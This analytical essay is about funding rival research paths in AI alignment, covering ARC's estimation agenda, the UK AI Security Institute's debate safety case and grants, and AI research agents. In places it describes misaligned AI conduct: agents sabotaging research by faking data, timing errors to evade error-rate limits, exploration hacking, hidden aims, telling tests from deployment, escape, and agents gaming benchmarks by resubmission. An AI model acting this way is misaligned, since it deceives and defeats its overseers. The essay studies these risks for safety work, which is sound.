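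The fifth part is closest to the original vault problem. A solution might detect, for example, that the predictor predicts the camera will show a diamond because of a fake picture rather than a real diamond. ARC's researchers have postponed this part while they try to understand why models perform well.

They have made the most progress on the first part. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports estimates for a simple type of network that were more accurate than sampling and didn't require running the network. Hilton compares this to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) shows how much harder it could be. The largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. ARC had failed to fully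 understand one with 432, and leading language models have many billions.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, raises another difficulty. An explanation of why a model performs well might leave out a hidden plan to misbehave later, because the plan doesn't contribute to that performance. But explaining everything else that doesn't affect performance, to catch such a plan, would take too much effort. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

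Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he thinks many of them would fail for related reasons. He considers ARC's plan the most promising single backup, but gives it only about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Those goals require finding explanations automatically, making the methods work on real-world data, and turning the explanations into good enough estimates. If these three steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 10 percent chance overall would mean about a 46 percent chance for each.

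### A contest with a score

The latest contest from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a much more objective test. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) asks for programs that estimate the average output of an untrained network with eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide. The entry with the lowest error within a fixed computing budget scores best. Entrants may use any method, including random sampling, and as much AI help as they like. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

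This contest is closer to an engine test stand, because it ranks entries by score and doesn't reject a method just because someone can imagine a network on which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants ideas, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improve ARC's understanding. But the contest tests only a small part of the plan. A program could win without being useful on a trained network, let alone one that was hiding information.

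AI can now help with the breaker's job too. ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than random sampling by a particular measure of error. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a counterexample. ARC's weaker claim, that such estimates can at least match sampling, is still open.

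AI is also getting better at the builder's job when there is a clear score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, which is much harder to supervise because no comparable benchmark shows whether a method has worked.

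## The UK AI Security Institute's debate agenda and its grants

Debate is a way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a less capable judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that honesty would be the winning strategy. Irving now works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose alignment team chose debate as its starting point in 2025. In February 2026 the institute and its partners announced grants for 60 alignment projects, many of which have little to do with debate.

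### How an argument could reveal the truth

Suppose an AI system reports that a new training method halves a model's errors. Its opponent replies that some of the test questions were in the training data. The first system disputes this, and the two keep narrowing their disagreement until it depends on a fact a person can check, such as whether a particular question appears in a particular file. If every false answer has a weak point and the opponent can always find it, a system that lies will lose the debate.

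The judge sees only a tiny part of the possible argument. If every claim rests on three others and the argument goes ten levels deep, it has 59,049 end points, and a debate reaches one of them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. They use M for the infeasible process of having judges consider every branch. Debate works if it gives nearly the same answers as M and M is nearly always right.

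In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time answer any question in a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for the judge to read. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other.

Real debaters have limited computing power, and by 2020 experiments with people had shown that obfuscated arguments are a serious problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument so tangled that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. According to UK AISI's research agenda, the honest side may need exponential time to refute an argument that the dishonest side can build in polynomial time. If building takes n² steps and refuting takes 2ⁿ, an argument of size 50 takes 2,500 steps to build and about a million billion to refute.

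The institute's researchers hope to solve this with prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The designers chose the rewards so that obfuscation should be a losing strategy.

The new protocol needs stable questions, whose answers would not change if the estimates were slightly different. Suppose an answer is right only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each has a probability of 0.99, the answer has a 0.37 chance of being right, but if each has a probability of 0.999, the chance is 0.90. An error of less than one percentage point in the estimates could therefore reverse the verdict. The protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, which is safe, but it will not be very useful if many research questions are unstable.

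### Four claims about a research agent

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The authors mainly worry that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To show that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

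1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent's error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The claim about training requires an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. Researchers must prove that debaters with realistic computing power can reach one, and then show that ordinary training would find it. The best theoretical evidence is that a computer can find the equilibrium of some simpler games in time proportional to their size. Buhl and colleagues consider this weak because their debate game is not one of those simpler games.

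They think the likeliest obstacle is exploration hacking, though they admit this is mostly a hunch. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain moves so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The company would need evidence that the model was not passing up large rewards in this way. Nobody yet knows how to get that evidence, which they call a major gap.

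Good play leads to correct answers only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and the judges are reliable. In practice, an AI model trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates. Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters would learn to exploit a bias that all the judges share. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who saw only one branch would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Some true answers, such as an experienced researcher's feeling that a project is not worth pursuing, may also be hard to defend step by step.

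Most experiments on debate bear on this second claim. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Other studies, from 2022 and 2024, did not find the same benefit when the debaters had little or no extra information. The second group seems more relevant to me, because a superhuman researcher's main advantage may be in reasoning, and quoting a page the judge has not seen cannot settle a disagreement about reasoning. But most of the experiments used one set of reading questions and short, simple debates, so neither group tests the institute's intended method well.

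To keep the error rate low in use, the company would continue the training. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the company would retrain the agent at regular intervals. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of steps between retrainings, T the total number of steps and ε′ the error rate that training leaves. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total harm would then be at most some constant times

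ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term comes from adapting to new situations, and it grows more slowly than the number of steps. The second comes from errors that training cannot remove, so it grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term. If the agent makes enough decisions, the company's safety depends mainly on how much harm one error can do and how rare such errors are.

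The last claim therefore needs an estimate of how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a paper. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and gets one in a thousand wrong, which is 10 errors on average. If errors are random and sabotage takes 30 of them, only about one run in four million would have enough, but if sabotage takes 15, about one run in twelve would.

But the errors may not be random. The institute warns in its agenda that a sufficiently advanced model could control when it fails. An agent that made 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the others would still average 10, so a limit on the average error rate would allow sabotage in as many as one run in three. Resetting the datacentre would not necessarily prevent this, because each copy could decide at random whether to cheat.

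The company would also check each finished paper in several debates and use it only if it passed them all. If a false paper had an independent 0.3 chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five would be about 0.002. But if it passed because of a bias that all the judges shared, the chance could stay near 0.3. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, extra programs likewise helped much less when several made the same mistake.

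Buhl and colleagues say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on alignment safety cases rarely does enough of this, and tends to justify a system after its developers have built it. This criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote long before anyone could use it, partly to decide what to research. But they work out only the threat of sabotaged papers in detail, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape to be covered by similar arguments.

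### Where the agenda has a second path

The table lists the paths that the sketch and the institute's agenda name for each claim. Most are proposals, and some may have nobody working on them.

| Claim | What it needs | Distinct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches good play | Proof that realistic debaters can reach equilibrium | **One**: a proof for the chosen protocol |
| | Evidence against exploration hacking | Six |
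| Good play means correct answers | No reward for obfuscated arguments | **One** main path: prover-estimator debate |
| | Stable questions | Three: make unstable questions stable, aim for honesty instead of correctness, or guard only against deliberate mistakes |
| | Reliable judges | Two: better judging procedures, or protocols that keep debaters from exploiting biases |
| Errors stay rare in use | Continued honesty in new situations | **One**: continued training |
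| Remaining errors are tolerable | Many bad actions needed for a disaster | **One** main path: isolation and checks, supported by threat modelling |

The six ideas for detecting exploration hacking are the clearest example of a parallel-path strategy:

- Train another model to predict how much reward the debater has left unexplored.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts, and use its best result as a minimum standard.
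- Use explanations of the network's internal workings, an approach that ARC is developing.
- Study how the network's weights respond to changes in training data, using a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory.
- Deliberately train models to hack exploration and see what stops them.
- Freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

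These paths are less independent than they look. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new ways to examine a model's internals, and only ARC's approach and singular learning theory clearly do this. If each of the six had an independent 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.74. If only those two could work, that chance would be 0.36.

The sketch offers no real substitute for continued training, which would not be enough where a single error could be catastrophic. For those cases, the sketch suggests holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them. It also suggests searching for situations that make a model misbehave and adding them to its training. It expresses little confidence in either idea.

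To support the last claim, the institute also wants "unexploitable search". If a request has many acceptable answers, a model could choose the one that best serves a hidden aim. For example, it could write a program that works but is easy to attack later. The agenda lists four methods that might make the choice random enough to prevent this. The methods are alternatives to one another, but they would supplement the isolated datacentre rather than replace it.

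Other methods could replace debate. Buhl and colleagues mention amplification and recursive reward modelling, two older proposals for helping people supervise stronger systems. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* adds consistency training, which needs no human labels. Buhl and colleagues think most of their argument would still apply with a better protocol, so researchers might not have to start again on the other claims if debate were replaced.

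The institute has also proposed a way to compare competing alignment methods. One team would give a model misaligned goals, using any training data and methods it liked within a computing limit. Another team would apply an alignment method without knowing what the first had done, and both would then check how much of the bad behaviour remained. This is much closer to setting off bombs inside a rocket engine than to ARC's approach of looking for counterexamples on paper. It tests only the goals that the first team can instil, but researchers could put every method through the same test.

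### Dividing the problem among many researchers

The institute's agenda says that which research is most useful depends on what others are doing, and that researchers often choose problems because they are appealing or tractable, leaving important areas neglected. The alignment team hopes to fix this by dividing the work with safety case sketches. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described breaking broad safety claims into smaller problems that people can tackle in parallel. The agenda calls most of its problems "parallelizable and modular" and says there are enough to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

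"Parallel" here mostly means that people work on different components at the same time. One group might look for situations that make a model misbehave while another designs debate protocols on the assumption that the first will succeed. This saves time, and it gives the first group a clear interface to aim for. But if either group fails, the other's work can't replace the missing component.

The sketch could also help researchers find rival approaches, because it specifies what each component must do but not always how. Part of the agenda would still be worth pursuing if debate failed. One reader who did not expect debate to work commented that many of the smaller problems would still be useful, and the institute's researchers agreed that this mattered.

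### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Australian government's AI safety institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) as backers. In the same release, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

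The fund is large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that the institute chose 101 for full applications and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects. The February announcements described the £27 million as available, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes it as awarded. The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but the same page says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute expects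 to offer other academic grants.

The institute judged first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria directly covers whether a project gives a neglected component a second path. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the problems by academic discipline because the institute wants experts from many fields to contribute. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) describes bringing in specialists in areas such as complexity theory, including people new to AI safety, as a core aim. Sorting by discipline helps a complexity theorist find a suitable question, but makes it harder to notice that a claim depends on a single path.

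### Which claims the grants serve

Public descriptions of ten awards give some idea of how the projects relate to the debate agenda. The institute's announcement describes three. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, describes a two-year grant that supports five full-time researchers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers four Canadian projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. In the table, I match each award to the claim it seems most likely to help, though several matches are loose.

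| Project | Nearest claim | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A more predictable training algorithm (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Training teaches good play | Show which solution training will reach |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Van Roy) | Training teaches good play | Explain how training produces dangerous systems |
| Learning from simulated physics data (Kahn) | Training teaches good play | Test what models really learn |
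| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi and colleagues) | Good play means correct answers | Find what data captures people's honest preferences |
| Online fine-tuning (Kong) | Errors stay rare in use | Test whether corrective training is trustworthy |
| Models' awareness of tests (ELLIS) | Errors stay rare in use | Study whether models can tell tests from real use |
| Estimating rare failures (Jiang) | Remaining errors are tolerable | Measure very small error rates |
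| Game theory for groups of AI agents (Jin) | Remaining errors are tolerable | Limit harm from agents that work together |
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Remaining errors are tolerable | Design rules and memory limits for AI systems |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | An alternative to debate | Build an honest system in a different way |

Scientist AI is the only clear rival to debate. Its developer, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, and trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. If this produced an honest system, a company might not need debate training. The company would still have to show that the system stayed honest in use and that its remaining errors were tolerable, so work on those claims could serve both approaches.

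Jin's project and the one by Bergemann and Morris may be partial rivals, since both use the economics of incentives to control AI systems. But Jin studies groups of agents, while Bergemann and Morris also study what a system should remember, so neither could fully replace the other. The other seven projects mostly complement one another.

None of the ten projects seems to be mainly about obfuscated arguments or exploration hacking, although Silverstein and Ganguli's work could help with the latter. The ten are not a random sample, and the other 50 may include projects on these problems. When UK AISI launched the fund, it said many of its listed alignment questions were about debate and similar methods, so some applicants probably chose those questions.

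Some rivals may also have other funders. Jiang plans to estimate rare failures with statistical tools from other fields, while ARC hopes to estimate them by analysing a network's structure. These two paths rely on quite different assumptions, so they are a better hedge than two statistical methods would be.

Kong's project matters most for the claim that errors will stay rare, because continued training is the only way the sketch offers to support that claim. Amii (2026), the Canadian institute where Kong works, says the project will test whether a statistical approach can correct bad behaviour as it develops. According to Brooks, it should show whether such training can be trusted for safety or whether AI systems need more fundamental safeguards. A negative result could keep other researchers from relying on continued training, but it would not give them a replacement.

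## Whether alignment funders could pay for rivals at each bottleneck

A funder could apply the parallel-path strategy to alignment by starting from a plan like the UK institute's argument for debate. The funder would list the components the plan requires, estimate which are least likely to be ready, and pay teams to try different approaches to those components. It would review the results on dates set in advance and decide which paths to keep, drop or combine.

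In the argument for debate, for example, only continued training supports the claim that an AI system will stay honest in use. The funder would look for a team with another way to support it, and tell both teams what the rest of the argument requires from their work. Each team would say at the start what result would count against its approach. Reviewers would also ask whether someone else was about to supply the component, the question that led ARIA to cancel its competition.

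### From a range of assumptions to a list of parts

Alignment researchers have argued for diverse approaches for years. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argued that different teams should start from different assumptions because nobody knew how future AI systems would work. For example, researchers who expect future systems to closely resemble current ones tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't are more likely to work from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to write down an AI system's goals or have it learn them from people, and whether a single system or a set of separately trained parts would be easier to make safe.

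On this view, a line of research is worth funding if it explores a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers could screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. This would presumably stop a funder's tastes from narrowing the range of research it supports.

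A funder can support work under every assumption about future AI and still miss a component. Ten teams with ten different views of future AI might all be trying to train an honest system, while nobody works out how to measure its rare failures. A grid with components down the side and assumptions across the top would help, because a component that nobody is working on would have an empty row. The grid would also show where all the teams working on a component share one uncertain assumption and could easily fail together.

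Funders now talk about diversity of approaches too, but they rarely organise it by component. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company funded the Alignment Project partly because today's dominant methods might not scale as it expects, in which case it would want outside work "uncorrelated" with its own. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is "spreading our bets" and has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

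Open Philanthropy (2025) divided its request for technical proposals into 21 research areas, starred its favourites and set a higher bar for several others, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. This attracts varied proposals, but the weakest claim in a safety argument might fall in an area with a higher bar, or outside all 21.

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026, comes closer to the proposal. Its founders are Geoffrey Irving, others from the UK institute's alignment team, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to pursue many research bets in parallel, any of which could fail. It believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets.

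Resolution also expects partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show which moments in training affect a model most, and debate could show what behaviour to encourage at those moments. The Manhattan Project used thermal diffusion similarly. But areas that fill each other's gaps are partly components of one solution rather than rivals, so five research areas may offer fewer than five separate chances of success.

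### A budget for seven teams

Suppose an agenda needs four independent components, and one team is working on each. The teams' chances of success are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agenda has a 0.043 chance. The funder can afford three more teams, each with the same chance of success as the team already working on that component. If it gives one to each of the three weaker components, and the paths are independent, the agenda's chance rises to

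0.9 × 0.84 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.17

Suppose instead that the weakest component has only a 0.2 chance of success because it is probably unachievable. It has a 0.25 chance of being achievable, and if it is, each path has a 0.8 chance of working. A second path raises the component's chance only to 0.24, so the third extra team does slightly more good as a third path to the component at 0.4 than as a second path to the weakest one. The table compares several ways to use the extra teams.

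| Extra teams | Independent paths | Weakest component may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Three for the component at 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Three for the component at 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.054 |
| One each for those at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.174 | 0.116 |
| One for the component at 0.6, two for the one at 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The difference between 0.116 and 0.119 is much smaller than the likely error in any of these estimates, so a funder can ignore it. Knowing whether the weakest component is achievable at all matters much more.

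It can therefore be worth paying for a study of whether the weakest component is achievable. If each team costs $6 million over three years, seven teams cost $42 million. A study that settled the question would have a 0.75 chance of saving that money, or $31.5 million on average, before subtracting the cost of the study. If the component is achievable, seven teams would give the agenda a 0.47 chance of success. Few studies could settle the question completely, and any study would take time. Even without a study, the funder might not lose the whole $42 million, because some of the other components could be useful elsewhere.

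The example also shows a problem with judging grants one at a time. Funded alone, the extra teams for the components at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would add 0.035, 0.026 and 0.017 to the agenda's chance of success, a total of 0.078. All three together would add 0.131 if the paths are independent, because improving one component helps the agenda more when the others are likely to work. Berger describes Coefficient's traditional method as comparing the good that each additional dollar would do. A grantmaker who does this for each proposal separately could reject all three teams even if they were worth funding as a group.

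### When researchers disagree about the parts

Researchers do not agree on what a safe AI system requires, so the funder's list could be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) includes steering a body of research among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Its example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A funder at the time might have listed detecting the aether as a required component and paid several teams to do it.

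Leaving out a component does limited harm to the plan. If the list misses a component with a 0.5 chance of success, every figure in the table above halves, but the order stays the same. The funder's only mistake is putting one extra team on the component at 0.6 when it would have done more good on the missing one.

The funder can reduce these errors by asking researchers with different views to write separate lists of critical components, then starting with the components that appear on several lists. For example, debate and LawZero's Scientist AI both need evidence that a system stays honest in use. A second path to that evidence would help if either agenda is right, while a second path to something only debate needs would help only if debate is right.

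Some researchers may reject the idea of a chain because they expect safety to come from many partial measures, none of them essential. If they are right, a missing component is not a disaster, the product rule does not apply, and the funder could reasonably judge each grant on its own merits.

### Whether there are enough people

Money is no longer the main limit for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The three extra teams in the example would cost $18 million over three years. Coefficient says that staff time is now its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

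Often even the first path is missing. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, writing as lukeprog, observed that most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, "let alone multiple". Funders had not received promising applications for most of these activities.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes how Coefficient tries to fill such gaps. Its staff identify something important that nobody is doing, find a founder and help start the project. This closely resembles finding a second path for a bottleneck, but it takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. Coefficient closed one request for proposals to make time for this work.

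The technical team was small for the amount of money it handled. It had three grant investigators in November 2025, according to Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). The team made more than 200 grants that year, or about 70 per investigator. Mendel, one of the three, said the strategy was underdeveloped and the team sometimes lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

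A colleague commented that without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and for research into models' internal workings. So a funder may need a varied staff to support different paths. Another commenter thought that most of Coefficient's grantmakers still lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest technical problems.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that a shortage of grantmakers explains the unspent money, and named five established organisations that could probably each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations wanted other donors, some further spending fell below Coefficient's standard, and some requests were waiting for review. The reader's objection is reasonable for established organisations, since renewing a grant to a familiar team should not take long. But a second path often needs a new team, so the shortage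 is a bigger problem for this proposal.

Funders could save some of their time by letting researchers make grants for them. A commenter on Mendel's post had approached roughly ten strong candidates for grantmaking jobs. Many did not want to leave their current work entirely but were interested in distributing money part-time.

The supply of researchers is harder to increase. Resolution says that the field is short of experienced people to start new organisations, and that its own hiring may make this worse. Its first staff came from two groups that were already working on alignment, so some of its paths already existed under other employers.

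If the funder can only split an existing team, each half must keep a little more than half of the original chance of success. For the component at 0.4, two independent halves do better than the whole team if each has a chance above

1 − √0.6 = 0.23

For the component at 0.2, each half needs more than 0.11. Some teams might manage this, but one that depends on a single exceptional person probably would not.

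Training more people helps if there is enough time. In 2019 Coefficient made its first grant to the program that became MATS, which trains alignment researchers. The first class under the MATS name had five fellows. MATS now runs several classes a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Funders can also recruit from other fields, which is less likely to weaken an existing path. Coefficient recently approved $10 million to help the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Researchers from cryptography and other fields have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). They want to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet that definition, as cryptographers do for secrecy.

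### Rivals that are too much alike

People from a new field may still rely on the same assumption as earlier researchers. RESI, ARIA and the theorists at Resolution all hope to express important safety properties mathematically. If nobody can do this for properties like honesty, much of their work could fail for the same reason. RESI also plans to look for proofs that certain goals are impossible, and a funder might want those results early.

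Putting rivals in one organisation can create another common cause of failure, as Scherer warned. Resolution has only one funder so far, Coefficient, and its research directors will all report to Irving. To protect variety, Resolution will give the directors considerable freedom to choose their research, hire staff and set their teams' culture.

Resolution accepts this risk for the sake of speed. It argues that if superintelligence arrives in a few years, separate organisations that share ideas only every six months will have very few chances to build on each other's work.

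A funder might also struggle to find people who will work hard on an approach they doubt. Suppose a component has a 0.4 chance of success with one team. Adding an enthusiastic second team with a 0.4 chance of its own would raise that to 0.64, while adding a reluctant team with a 0.2 chance would raise it to only 0.52, half the improvement. Researchers who reject an approach may also be right. If people who started with very different ideas all come to favour one method, that is some evidence for it.

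The funder should therefore look for people who already believe in the neglected approach, and let them keep their own views. In the recent post *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the researchers who joined wrote that they were not endorsing all of Resolution's other work and did not expect to always agree with its priorities. They had also worried that automating alignment research could speed up AI development in general. An organisation that required everyone to support its overall strategy might have lost them.

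### Results that only look right

Extra paths help most when a test can show which ones work. Bowkis and colleagues explain that such testing is difficult in alignment because nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

The result could be worse than having no solution, because a company might release a dangerous system that it believed was safe. To see how extra paths affect this risk, let g be the chance that a path works and f the chance that a bad path passes the test anyway. Suppose that working paths always pass, and the funder picks at random among those that do. With n independent paths, the chance of picking one that works is

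[g / (g + (1 − g)f)] × [1 − ((1 − g)(1 − f))ⁿ]

The table shows what happens when each path has a 0.4 chance of working.

| Chance that a bad path passes | Paths | Picks a working path | Picks a bad path | Finds nothing that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
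| 0.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.002 |

When half of all bad paths pass, a second path raises the chance of picking a working one by 0.12 and the chance of picking a bad one by 0.09. With five paths, the funder almost always finds one that passes, but that path is bad 43 percent of the time. If the funder honestly reported that nothing works, developers would at least know to wait or keep looking.

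A better test helps much more here. With two paths, reducing a bad path's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of picking a working path from 0.52 to 0.62 and cuts the chance of picking a bad one from 0.39 to 0.09. The funder should treat the test as another component, and often as the bottleneck. Rival teams can also help with testing, because each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's results.

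Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to improve the tests. In one, a team has an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The organisers would know where the errors were, so they could measure which methods of review work best. This would be a start, though it would not show how reviewers handle errors that nobody planted.

### AI systems as extra research teams

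AI systems could relieve the shortage of researchers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for two full days would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and improve their methods, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using agents to find promising methods that people can refine.

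But most of the agents' methods were similar. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent trained it to prefer some responses over others. Giving the five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not improve their results.

On these problems, the similarity did little harm. Agents that explored more kinds of method did not score better, and agents switched methods when another worked better. A shared forum also seemed to help them build on each other's findings, although this came from a single run. The similarity would matter more for an unsolved problem where the usual approach fails.

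Chen and colleagues found an inexpensive way to make the agents less predictable, which was to have another model reject any proposal that was not novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the average human idea. In later behavioural tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A funder could use the same filter to look for second paths, but would still have to test the methods that passed.

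Automation may run into trouble at the testing stage. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which automatic benchmarks scored. One person spending a working day on each would need about seven years to check them all. Even with the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems' mistakes will be harder to find than human ones. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a deception test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

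Large amounts of AI research could also create false confidence. Suppose a funder thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten papers would on its own double the odds of safety. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1. If they all depend on the same questionable theory of how models behave, they might provide little more evidence than one paper, leaving the odds closer to 2 to 1. Ten AI systems with the same training could easily produce ten papers that share such a theory.

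When AI can do research cheaply, the bottleneck therefore shifts from finding paths to judging them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as automation advances, human researchers will become more like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Resolution hopes that mathematical theory can help, because an idea supported by both a proof and an experiment has passed two different kinds of check. But Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

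AI agents seem most useful now for research on components with a clear measure of success. A funder could let agents try many paths to those components and move people to components where success is hard to recognise. It could also ask experts to develop new tests for the agents to use.

### Who can start, stop and combine paths

Nobody in alignment has the authority Groves had over the Manhattan Project, but philanthropies, governments and AI companies each have some of his powers, as the table shows.

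| | Philanthropies | Governments | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a path | Quickly, if they can find people | More slowly, but with many kinds of expert | Quickly, with their own staff and models |
| Stop a path | Can end their own funding | Can end their own programs | Can reassign their own staff |
| Combine paths | By persuasion or conditions on grants | By setting common requirements | Directly, but only inside the company |
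| Main weakness | Little control over how companies use the results | Slower decisions and changing priorities | Commercial pressure and less variety |

Philanthropies can act quickly. Coefficient approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution received its $160 million grant after six weeks. The UK institute took about seven months from launching the Alignment Project to announcing its grants, though it had far more applicants to consider.

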